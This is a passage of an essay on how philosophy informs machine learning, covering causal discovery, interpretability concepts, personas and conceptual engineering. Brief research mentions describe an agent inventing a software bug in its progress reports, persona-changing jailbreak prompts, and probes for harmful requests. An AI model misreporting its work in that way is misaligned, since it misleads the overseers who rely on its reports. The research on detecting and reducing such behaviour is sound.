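2. It removes the link between any two variables that are independent. Rain and the sprinkler lose theirs.
3. It then looks for pairs that become independent when a third variable is held fixed, then two others, and so on. Among wet days, people slip equally often whether or not it rained, and the same is true among dry days. The link between rain and slipping goes, as does the one between the sprinkler and slipping.
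4. Three links remain, and each of them involves the wet pavement. The algorithm now looks for directions. Rain and the sprinkler are independent overall, but not among wet days. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was on, it rained half of the time, but if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. This pattern arises when two causes share an effect, so the arrows run from rain and from the sprinkler to the wet pavement.
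5. If slipping also caused the wet pavement, rain and slipping would be independent overall. They aren't, so the last arrow runs from the wet pavement to slipping.

The algorithm has recovered every cause without an experiment on the sprinkler. But if the records covered only rain, wet pavement and slipping, it would find the links and could not determine their direction. It assumes that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones, that causes don't run in circles, and that no two influences cancel out exactly.

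Scientists run this algorithm on data, which is better evidence of use than a citation. In 2010, the statistician Marloes Maathuis and colleagues used it to predict what would happen to yeast cells if particular genes were deleted, and climate scientists use a version for time series. But the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma developed a similar method at about the same time as the philosophers did, so science would probably have had something like it anyway. The philosophers also proved theorems and wrote software, which is much more than supplying a concept.

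### Carnap and Solomonoff

Rudolf Carnap, one of the leading logical positivists, wanted a logic that would say how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis. Suppose we draw three balls from a bag, and each is red or blue. There are eight possible sequences. If we give each the same probability, then after two reds the chance of a third is still one half, so we would never learn from experience. In the system that Carnap favoured in 1950, each possible *number* of reds, from none to three, gets the same probability, a quarter. Three reds can come in only one order, which gets the whole quarter. Two reds and a blue can come in three orders, so "red, red, blue" gets a twelfth. After two reds, the probability of a third is:

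(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4

Ray Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago from 1946 to 1950, while Carnap was teaching there. He was already interested in how people infer general patterns from examples, and *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* records that he exchanged views with Carnap. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) dates algorithmic probability, Solomonoff's own answer to this question, to 1960. When he published the full theory in 1964, he put the problem in Carnap's terms, as finding the degree to which the sequence so far confirms each possible next symbol.

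Solomonoff replaced Carnap's bags of balls with computer programs. Every program that would print the sequence seen so far gets a weight that halves with each extra bit of its length. Suppose the sequence is 01010101. A 10-bit program that prints "01" forever predicts 0 next. A 20-bit program might print the same eight digits and then a 1. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ times the weight, so if these were the only two programs, the odds on 0 would be 1,024 to 1.

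Hilary Putnam had meanwhile found a flaw in Carnap's project. For any method of prediction that a computer can carry out, a computer can also generate a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one to which the method gives the lower probability. The sequence therefore follows a definite rule, but the method never learns it. Solomonoff's theory avoids this problem and can learn any pattern that a computer could generate, but no computer can calculate its predictions exactly.

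Carnap seems to have given Solomonoff a way of stating the question, but Solomonoff worked out the answer himself, and scientists never widely adopted Carnap's formula. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov also independently arrived at the idea of measuring a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Some researchers have recently returned to Solomonoff's theory to try to explain why large neural networks learn so well. If they cite Solomonoff and not Carnap, a citation count won't reflect Carnap's contribution.

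### "Prove it!"

Williams and colleagues imagine a sceptic who asks them to prove that philosophers can help interpretability researchers make progress. They answer with causal abstraction, related work on how causes act through intermediate steps, and the experiments on introspection. For the work on causation, their evidence is that influential papers cite philosophers. They list thirteen works, but five are by Pearl and Joseph Halpern, both computer scientists. Their case is stronger than this evidence suggests, because Woodward's theory shaped the definitions in causal abstraction, and Long helped to design one of the introspection experiments.

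Williams and colleagues consider another objection, that interpretability researchers already engage with philosophy, so there is no problem to solve. They reply that the papers they have just mentioned are "exceptions, not the rule", and conclude that philosophers have a great deal left to offer. A sceptic could explain the small number of papers equally well by saying that most of what philosophers offer is not worth taking up.

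To decide between the two, we would need to know how many proposals failed, and almost nobody records that. A list of 20 successes would look the same whether philosophers had made 100 proposals to biologists or 10,000. The difference matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to employ a philosopher. Most proposals by scientists also fail, so a fair study would follow proposals by both groups from the date of publication.

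Interpretability is young enough that someone could list every proposal philosophers made to the field in, say, 2023 and find out what became of each. They would have to count proposals rather than papers, because proposals in the same paper can fare differently. Levinstein and Herrmann's paper of that year contains one success, the test on negated sentences, and one proposal that has had little effect so far, the warning that probes might track scientific opinion instead of truth.

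## Can researchers make their own concepts, or do they need new words?

Interpretability researchers coined some of their most useful terms to describe what they had just found. Olah and colleagues used the term "superposition" in 2020 after following a car detector through InceptionV1. One layer had a neuron for cars, but the next layer spread the same information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Physicists and earlier neural network researchers already used the word, but this observation gave it a definite meaning, and researchers working with toy models in 2022 turned it into a hypothesis.

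The term "induction head" started in a similar way. Most language models contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier pieces of text to later ones. Suppose a story mentions "Marlow", which the model processes as two pieces, "Mar" and "low", and the model has just reached "Mar" again.

1. When the name first appeared, one attention head recorded at "low" that the piece before it was "Mar".
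2. At the second "Mar", the induction head looks for a place with that record and finds "low".
3. It copies "low" forward, which makes the model more likely to write it next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked this out from the weights of models with only two layers. Anyone can look for induction heads in another model by giving it a random sequence twice, since the model can predict the second copy only by using the first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that the heads form during a short period early in training, when models also suddenly get better at using earlier text. The evidence that the heads cause this improvement was strong for small models but only correlational for larger ones.

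In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped develop causal abstraction, says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models. He is responding to the complaint that interpretability has led to no major innovations. State space models are an alternative to attention that compress earlier input into a fixed-size memory. The designers of H3, one of the improved models, tested earlier state space models on a task based on induction heads, found that they mostly failed, and built a layer that could solve it.

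Another of Potts's examples shows that analysis can improve a model without introducing new concepts or words. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the early layers of an image classifier detected, saw that the first layer sampled images too coarsely, and corrected the problem.

### Judging concepts by their use

Neel Nanda, who helped to discover induction heads, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and tracks its progress on "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or probes, and designing new ones only when these fail. It still allows curiosity-driven research,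 but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

The team had learned this partly from its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Earlier in 2025, it tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds of trick prompt missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly, while classifiers that used autoencoder entries did worse. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

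Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it is still worth trying to understand networks fully. If two explanations predict the same behaviour, researchers may have to know the mechanism to tell which is right. He also thinks the ambitious programme is making progress. His team had trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, and could then trace small, complete circuits, such as one that determines whether a string in code should end with a single or double quotation mark. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that the two standards don't coexist well, because researchers keep methods that beat simple baselines even if the methods haven't helped anyone understand the network.

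Induction heads support Gao's position more than Nanda's. Nobody had a practical use for a two-layer model in 2021, so a team that required success on a proxy task might have stopped before finding anything. But we remember induction heads because they turned out to be useful, and we have no comparable list of curiosities that led nowhere. The work on autoencoders is also a reason someone would want a deadline.

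A proxy task can show that a concept is unnecessary for a particular job, but not that the concept is wrong. Researchers who use proxy tasks still need concepts, because somebody has to decide what counts as a harmful request before a probe can detect one.

### A researcher's use of Kuhn

In January 2025, Lee Sharkey complained in a survey that mechanistic interpretability lacked paradigmatic clarity. Five months later, in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) drew on the philosophy of science himself to argue that the field did have a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and 1980s connectionism. Researchers took from these fields the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can involve many neurons. They also took methods, such as searching for the input that most excites a neuron, and a standard for what is worth publishing. For example,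 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one that responds to Donald Trump.

Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two waves. Researchers in the first wave studied individual neurons and circuits, but could not explain why so many neurons each responded to unrelated things. Researchers in the second wave explained this by superposition and turned to autoencoders, but they have run into problems and are now in what Kuhn called a crisis. A third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts that add up to the original weights. Sharkey thinks this method would also clearly define a feature, as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

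Adam Shai, another researcher, replied by copying Sharkey's argument with "activations" in place of "parameters". The new version read about as well, which suggests that the definition moves the difficulty from "feature" to "mechanism". Shai also asked what researchers should do differently if Sharkey was right about the paradigm, and Sharkey answered that he was not sure it made much practical difference. Scientists often judge philosophy by whether it changes what researchers do, and by that standard Sharkey's argument was interesting but had little effect.

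*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* uses Kuhn to reach the opposite conclusion, which suggests that his terms are too loose to decide the matter. But it also gives a good hypothetical example of a missing concept. Some researchers notice a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and they decide that it must be "polysemantic". The quantity is entropy, and the two changes seem unrelated to them only because they lack that concept.

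### Teaching a model a new word

If networks use concepts that people don't have, philosophers and experimenters may both lack words for them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) therefore propose new words, both for concepts that people want to teach models and for concepts that people need to learn from them. Been Kim and her colleagues had already extracted concepts of the second kind from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and chosen positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters became better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's moves, although the concepts had no names.

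A language model first converts each word, or part of a word, into a vector called its embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a word by adding one new vector and freezing the rest of the model. They write prompts that contain the new word, pair them with responses that show the intended concept, and adjust the vector to make such responses more likely. If each embedding has 2,000 numbers, they train only the 2,000 in the new vector. The model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

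The researchers tried the method on two concepts. One new word let them control the length of a model's responses, and another made its responses to the same prompt more varied. These results show that the method works, but not that our existing vocabulary is inadequate, because the researchers used the existing words "length" and "variety" to choose the training examples.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence. The researchers asked models to explain the new words, then replaced each word in a prompt with the model's explanation to see whether it had the same effect. Some explanations worked even though they made little sense to a person. For example, a model that had learned a word for very short answers offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking for "a lack answer" produced shorter answers.

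So models can use a familiar word in a sense that isn't in any dictionary. But a person can type a word that reliably changes a model's behaviour and still not understand it. The grandmasters had to study examples, and people would probably have to do the same for most machine concepts, even those that have names.

### Would a better science still speak of beliefs?

The philosopher Paul Churchland expected scientists to replace much more of our vocabulary. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), he argued that folk psychology is a theory, and a poor one, because it explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness and has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks. Chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston, then concluded that it didn't exist. Churchland thought that scientists could reach the same conclusion about beliefs and desires.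 He later suggested describing brains by activation vectors and the operations that transform them, which is close to how interpretability researchers now describe networks.

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used a neural network to argue that if our minds work as it does, we have no beliefs. They trained the network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. We normally think of beliefs as separate, so that a person can lose one and keep the rest. But no single weight in the network held the information that dogs have fur, because the network used the same weights to judge all the statements.

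Later experiments suggest that conclusion was hasty. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes a change to the weights in one layer of a language model that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then completed other sentences about the tower as if it were there, and kept most unrelated facts. So a fact can be edited separately from most others even if no single weight stores it.

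Dennett defended the view that people really have beliefs, without requiring a separate internal state for each belief. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A woman answers the telephone and says that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and should pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the movements of countless particles, and would find the human's success miraculous. Dennett concluded that the Martian had missed something real, a pattern that we describe in terms of beliefs and desires.

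Churchland could be right that nothing inside a model corresponds neatly to a belief, and Dennett could also be right that talking about beliefs helps us predict what the model will write. They would still disagree about whether such predictions are enough to say that beliefs exist, and no experiment could decide that. But researchers can compare how well each philosopher's vocabulary predicts new behaviour, and may find that talking about beliefs works well for predicting a model's conversations but badly for predicting its arithmetic.

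Goldstein and Levinstein give another reason to examine more than internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each major theory of representation, but they treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question.

### Names that promise too much

Computer scientists have warned against describing programs in mental terms since at least the 1970s. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND will easily come to believe that it understands. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands.

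Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a similar complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They objected to technical terms, such as "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior", whose ordinary meanings suggest a result that nobody has shown. They did not want to ban such words, since a comparison with human thought can inspire good research if the writer qualifies it properly.

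### The global workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, borrows the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. According to Baars, the brain contains many specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can access.

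Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, their "Jacobian lens" finds the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They calculate the effect of a small change in the activations and average it over 1,000 texts. If a step along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.8 in every text, its average effect is 0.8. If a step along another raises the score by 2.4 in one text and has no effect in the other 999, its average effect is only 0.0024.

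First direction: (1,000 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.8

Second direction: (1 × 2.4) / 1,000 = 0.0024

The lens favours the first direction because the second works only in one special context. The team uses the term "J-space" for whatever the model represents by combining a few of these word directions. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The researchers then tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasons with these representations. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials on 50 such questions.

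In another test, the researchers divided the model's representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the part inside the J-space with another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the part outside.

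Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, such as French.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
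| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |

The model evidently used the J-space to report the language or reason about it, but could write Spanish without the J-space. This resembles the difference between deliberate and automatic behavior in people.

The team also used the theory to design an unusual training method. If a model reasons with things it could say, then training it to reflect differently when asked should also change its behaviour when nobody asks. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without prompting it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when they removed the directions for ethical words.

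### How outsiders responded

Anthropic published three invited responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory, called the finding a landmark. They also noted that the brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each piece of text. It was also unclear whether concepts enter the J-space in the sudden, all-or-nothing way that they enter human consciousness, though later analyses found some evidence of this.

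Their comments led to new experiments while Gurnee and colleagues were still writing. One adapted a test from Larry Jacoby's memory research. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was asked either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how people suppress an automatic response.

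A second commentary came from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, the philosopher who had helped to design earlier tests of introspection. They divided the claim into three. The weakest is that a model can report and reason with some of its representations but not others, and they found the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They were not convinced of this, because directions that the lens selects for their effect on speech will tend to have wide effects even if they have nothing else in common.

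The strongest claim is that models have the workspace the theory describes, which connects separate specialised modules, but Gurnee and colleagues had not shown that models contain such modules. Butlin and colleagues also point out that "access consciousness", the philosopher Ned Block's term for information being available for reasoning and report, does not settle whether there is any subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues likewise take no position on experience.

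Nanda, who wrote the third commentary, reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was persuaded that models store intermediate results in what he called a "cognitive space" or "working memory". He thought the comparison with a global workspace was the paper's least interesting claim, and he did not feel qualified to assess it.

The borrowed term "workspace" gets a mixed result on McDermott's test. It was a good guide to which experiments to run, but so far it describes their results only loosely. "J-space" is nearly as neutral a name as G0034, and all the measurements make sense without the word "workspace". Without workspace theory, however, the researchers would have had less reason to compare automatic with deliberate tasks, and Dehaene and Naccache might not have proposed their experiments. Nanda grants that the hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions, though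 he warns that it is easy to read too much into this afterwards.

### From simulators to personas

Another group of words concerns who or what is speaking when a chatbot answers. In September 2022, someone writing as Janus published "Simulators" on the forum LessWrong. Janus compared a language model to the laws of physics, which govern everything that happens but have no goals. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters whose words it produces "simulacra". One model can write both sides of an argument, so it makes more sense to ask what a character wants than what the model wants.

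Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we can say a chatbot lies, for example, if we mean that it is playing someone who lies. Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A model says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates that final answer, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well. A person would have chosen one object at the start, but the model apparently had not. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) similarly treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe.

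Researchers at Anthropic made part of this vocabulary measurable in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). They had three open models play 275 characters, recorded the average activations for each, and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. It separated characters that resemble a helpful assistant, such as a consultant, from stranger ones, such as a ghost. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. Limiting how far its activations could drift from that end cut harmful responses to prompts designed to change its persona by about half.

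This shows that "persona" corresponds to something researchers can find and change, but not that the assistant is only a role. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude played another character, its J-space marked the responses as fictional. The model therefore seems to distinguish one part from the others, which poses a problem for Shanahan and his co-authors, who wrote that it is role play all the way down. They could reply that the assistant is the part the model plays most often, and that a character can regard other characters as fictional.

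In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what we are talking to, if we are talking to something. His answer is a virtual entity that lasts as long as the conversation thread that serves as its memory. He rejects the model as an answer because the same weights are used in many conversations and may support opposite views in two of them. He also rejects the hardware, because a company can move a conversation from one computer to another. Chalmers says the virtual entity has "quasi-beliefs", meaning roughly that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs, whether or not it really has any.

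Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers's account deals with the machinery of conversation and avoids the more interesting problem of experience. But that machinery matters to anyone training a truth probe. Researchers usually train such a probe on many separate prompts and treat them all as evidence about one believer, but if Chalmers is right, each prompt may involve a different believer.

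Researchers could test this by persuading a model of a claim in one conversation and of its opposite in another, then applying the same probe to both. If the readings change with the conversation, the probe is tracking something like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs. If the readings stay the same while the answers differ, the model has kept some information about the claim that neither conversation changed, and it may be better to say that the user persuaded a "persona".

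## What must a revised concept do to be adopted in machine learning?

It is harder to change the meaning of a word that thousands of people already use, such as "fairness", "intelligence" or "interpretability", than to define a new term such as "J-space". In *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, the philosophers Grote and Huang (2026) ask what an attempt to change such a word's meaning needs to succeed. They call the activity conceptual engineering, which involves identifying the purpose a concept should serve, finding where it falls short, and proposing a new meaning that would serve the purpose better. In 2000, for example, Sally Haslanger proposed defining "woman" by women's subordinate position in society, because she wanted a concept that would help people resist oppression.

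### Fish and piscis

In 1950, Rudolf Carnap described an earlier form of conceptual engineering called "explication", which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one. He listed four criteria for the new concept: similarity to the old one, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. A concept is fruitful if scientists can use it to state many general laws.

Carnap's example was "fish", a word that people once applied to whales. Zoologists replaced the old concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called "piscis", that excludes whales and dolphins. "Fish breathe through gills" is false if whales count as fish, but it holds for nearly all members of piscis.

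*Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) points out a conflict between two of Carnap's criteria for a revised concept, similarity to the old concept and fruitfulness. Carnap wanted people to be able to use the new concept in most cases where they had used the old one, yet he also wrote that the everyday concept fish and its zoological replacement, piscis, "do not even approximately coincide". Zoologists learned more with piscis because it differed from fish.

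An explication can also split a concept in two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives Carnap's treatment of "confirm" as an example. Suppose 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 99 per cent of those who have it and 5 per cent of those who don't. The probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease is:

(0.01 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17 per cent

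The result confirms the disease if "confirm" means "make more likely", but not if it means "make likely". Carnap admitted that he had mixed up the two meanings in parts of his first edition. Interpretability researchers could easily mix them up too, since a successful probe makes it more likely that a model represents French but may not make it likely.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when stated exactly. That is a good answer for "confirm" but a less convincing one for "fair", because a rejected applicant who asks whether a bank treated her fairly may get an exact answer to a different question.

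### Five jobs for a concept

Grote and Huang describe five jobs that concepts do in machine learning, and give examples of concepts that do them badly.

Some concepts unify research. "Overfitting", which means learning the quirks of the training data, describes the same failure in a simple statistical model and a huge neural network. "Robustness" unifies research less well. Some researchers call an image classifier robust if it withstands deliberate changes that people can't see. Others mean it still works when conditions change naturally, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether a model is robust without disagreeing about any fact. But Grote and Huang don't think everyone has to share a definition. Researchers on fairness define it in many ways, but they can still use the word to work out which conferences to attend and which problems belong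 to their field.

Other concepts help researchers explain their results. A "performative prediction" changes the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts crime in one district and the police send more officers there, they will record more crime, and the model will look accurate even if it learned nothing general. A concept can also become too narrow to explain what researchers observe. "Regularisation" used to mean techniques that people add to stop a model from overfitting, such as switching off random neurons during training. When researchers found that deep networks often generalise well without these techniques, they introduced "implicit regularisation" for the hypothesis that the ordinary training procedure already favours simple solutions.

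Concepts can also guide the development of new systems. Today's language models are built on an architecture called the transformer. According to Grote and Huang, its designers seem to have taken only the basic idea of attention from cognitive science, that of focusing on what is relevant and ignoring the rest, without any detailed theory of how brains do it. Loose borrowing does little harm when the aim is to invent something, but it is riskier when researchers use "empathy" or "theory of mind" to assess a model, because tests designed for people can miss weaknesses that people don't have.

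The last two jobs are practical ones, helping developers choose between models and helping governments regulate them. European anti-discrimination law is deliberately general so that each country can adapt it to its own circumstances. Engineers need an exact statistic to train or test a model, but no single statistic can account for all those circumstances. A definition of discrimination that suits engineers may therefore suit courts badly, and vice versa.

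### Keeping or dropping "interpretability"

"Interpretability" is supposed to help people choose between models. If a bank decides to use only interpretable models for loans, it has to know which models are interpretable.

Studying how people already use a word is one way to find out what a revised concept must do. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines models that most people call interpretable, such as linear models and decision trees, and asks what makes them so. A linear model might add 2 points for each year in a job and subtract 5 for each missed payment, so the bank can see how much each fact contributes to a score. A decision tree applies a series of tests, so the bank can follow one applicant's path to a refusal. These are different kinds of understanding, and people can lose both if the model is large enough.

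Maya Krishnan proposed in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that we stop using the word "interpretability" for this purpose. As Grote and Huang describe her argument, the word covers too many things, and people want interpretability mainly as a means to something else. She would have them name their particular goal and the information it requires. For example, a doctor who has to combine a model's prediction with her own judgement needs to know how uncertain the prediction is. A rejected applicant might need to know what to change before applying again. Both could get this information from a model whose workings nobody can follow.

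In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) distinguish two tasks for philosophers, clarifying the notion of interpretability and explaining its value. Krishnan's work on its value is more useful to the bank, which could know exactly what "interpretable" means and still not know which model to choose. But someone who wants to replace a word has to know everything people use it for, and Räz's approach can help with that.

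Researchers have not dropped the word "interpretability", which is also the name of their field. They could keep it as a name and still follow Krishnan when they evaluate a method. Neel Nanda's team did something similar when it adopted proxy tasks, though it did so because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders.

### The conditions for uptake

Grote and Huang think it is easier to change a concept in machine learning than in everyday speech, because a few influential papers or a new textbook definition may be enough. They set two main conditions. The new concept has to refer to roughly the same things as the old one, and researchers have to be able to operationalise it, or turn it into something they can compute or test. The first condition can't be very strict, because zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which once included whales, with the narrower concept piscis, which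 excludes them.

One revised concept that has succeeded in machine learning is a definition of intelligence. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

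Chollet also published a benchmark of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The benchmark later became the basis of a competition with a million-dollar prize. Grote and Huang credit the benchmark with spreading his definition, but a laboratory can report a score on the puzzles without accepting the definition.

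### Differential privacy

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006. It limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the fact that a dataset includes that person's information. Take two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For every possible set of published results, the method has to satisfy:

P(results from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(results from the other) + δ

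The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance that can be zero. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually makes the results less accurate.

A survey technique from the 1960s shows how this works. Researchers ask people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs, and each person secretly tosses a coin. After heads, they answer truthfully. After tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" with a probability of 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with a probability of 1/4. No answer is more than three times as likely from one of them as from the other, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1, and δ is 0. A "yes" proves nothing about the person who gave it, but the researchers can still estimate the total. If 40 per cent of a large group say "yes", the share who have taken drugs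 is about:

(0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 30 per cent

Grote and Huang report that companies and governments increasingly use differential privacy. Its guarantee holds in the worst case, and people with different interests can negotiate over the same two numbers. Its formal definition helped policymakers, although in the case of discrimination law, exactness caused trouble.

Differential privacy covers only part of what people mean by privacy. Suppose a study finds that smokers get a certain disease, and an insurer then charges a known smoker more. She may feel that the insurer knows too much about her, but the study would have found the same thing without her data, so it did not violate differential privacy. A government also can't determine which ε to choose from the mathematics alone.

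### Fairness

Fairness has been harder to revise. Two popular criteria are "equalised odds" and "predictive parity". A lender satisfies equalised odds if it approves the same share of the people who would repay in each group, and the same share of those who would default. It satisfies predictive parity if the people it approves repay at the same rate in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
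| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Would default and get a loan | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Share of loans repaid | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

This lender satisfies equalised odds but not predictive parity. When groups repay at different rates, a lender that sometimes lends to people who default can't satisfy both in practice. Some people concluded from such theorems that the concept of algorithmic fairness is inconsistent.

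The philosopher Fabian Beigang answered them in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023). He clarified the reason for each criterion, modified both in ways meant to preserve their appeal, and proved that a model can satisfy both modified versions at once. His criteria are close to the originals and mathematically exact. Grote and Huang present them as a notable case of conceptual engineering, but don't describe anyone using them in practice. Meeting Grote and Huang's two conditions is evidently not enough for a concept to be adopted. By contrast, Chollet's benchmark offered a prize, and differential privacy helped organisations that wanted to publish data without exposing anyone. A lender who already satisfies one fairness criterion may have little reason to adopt a new pair.

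Sometimes other people supply the way to measure a revised concept. Babic and Johnson-King (2025) judge fairness by whether a decision-maker applies different thresholds to different groups, for example by requiring one group to be more likely to repay a loan. A model's thresholds may not be explicit, but statisticians had already developed ways to infer them from its decisions. Grote and Huang conclude only that this makes it possible in principle to adopt the account.

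Intersectional fairness is difficult even to measure. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw and others have argued that black women face disadvantages beyond the sum of those that come from being black and those that come from being a woman. A lender should therefore check combinations of characteristics, but ten yes-or-no characteristics give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, so 10,000 applicants would provide only about ten people per group. If the lender approves half of such applicants in the long run, chance alone will often produce between three and seven approvals in a group of ten.

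Some statisticians have proposed methods that relax the requirements for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues (2024) object that this lowers the standard for people who are often already marginalised. They propose instead testing whether every group receives a minimum standard of treatment. This test works better with little data but is a much weaker requirement. If the minimum were an approval rate of 40 per cent, a lender could approve 45 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another and still pass.

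Even without more data, the lender could repeatedly change only the stated sex and religion on an application and see whether the model's decision changes. But this wouldn't detect a disadvantage that reaches the model through income or postcode.

### Success without philosophers

Grote and Huang wrote their paper to help philosophers influence machine learning, but neither Chollet nor the inventors of differential privacy are professional philosophers. The proposals they discuss that do come from philosophers (Krishnan, Beigang, and Babic and Johnson-King) seem to have had less effect on practice. Grote and Huang chose these cases as illustrations, and there are too few to show that philosophers generally do worse.

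The cases show that people can successfully engineer concepts without training in philosophy. Köhler goes further in *Good classification matters* (2025), arguing that conceptual engineering is already a core part of data scientists' work, because they have to make choices about classification at every stage. Someone who builds a model to predict "creditworthiness", for instance, has to decide whether one late payment counts against a borrower.

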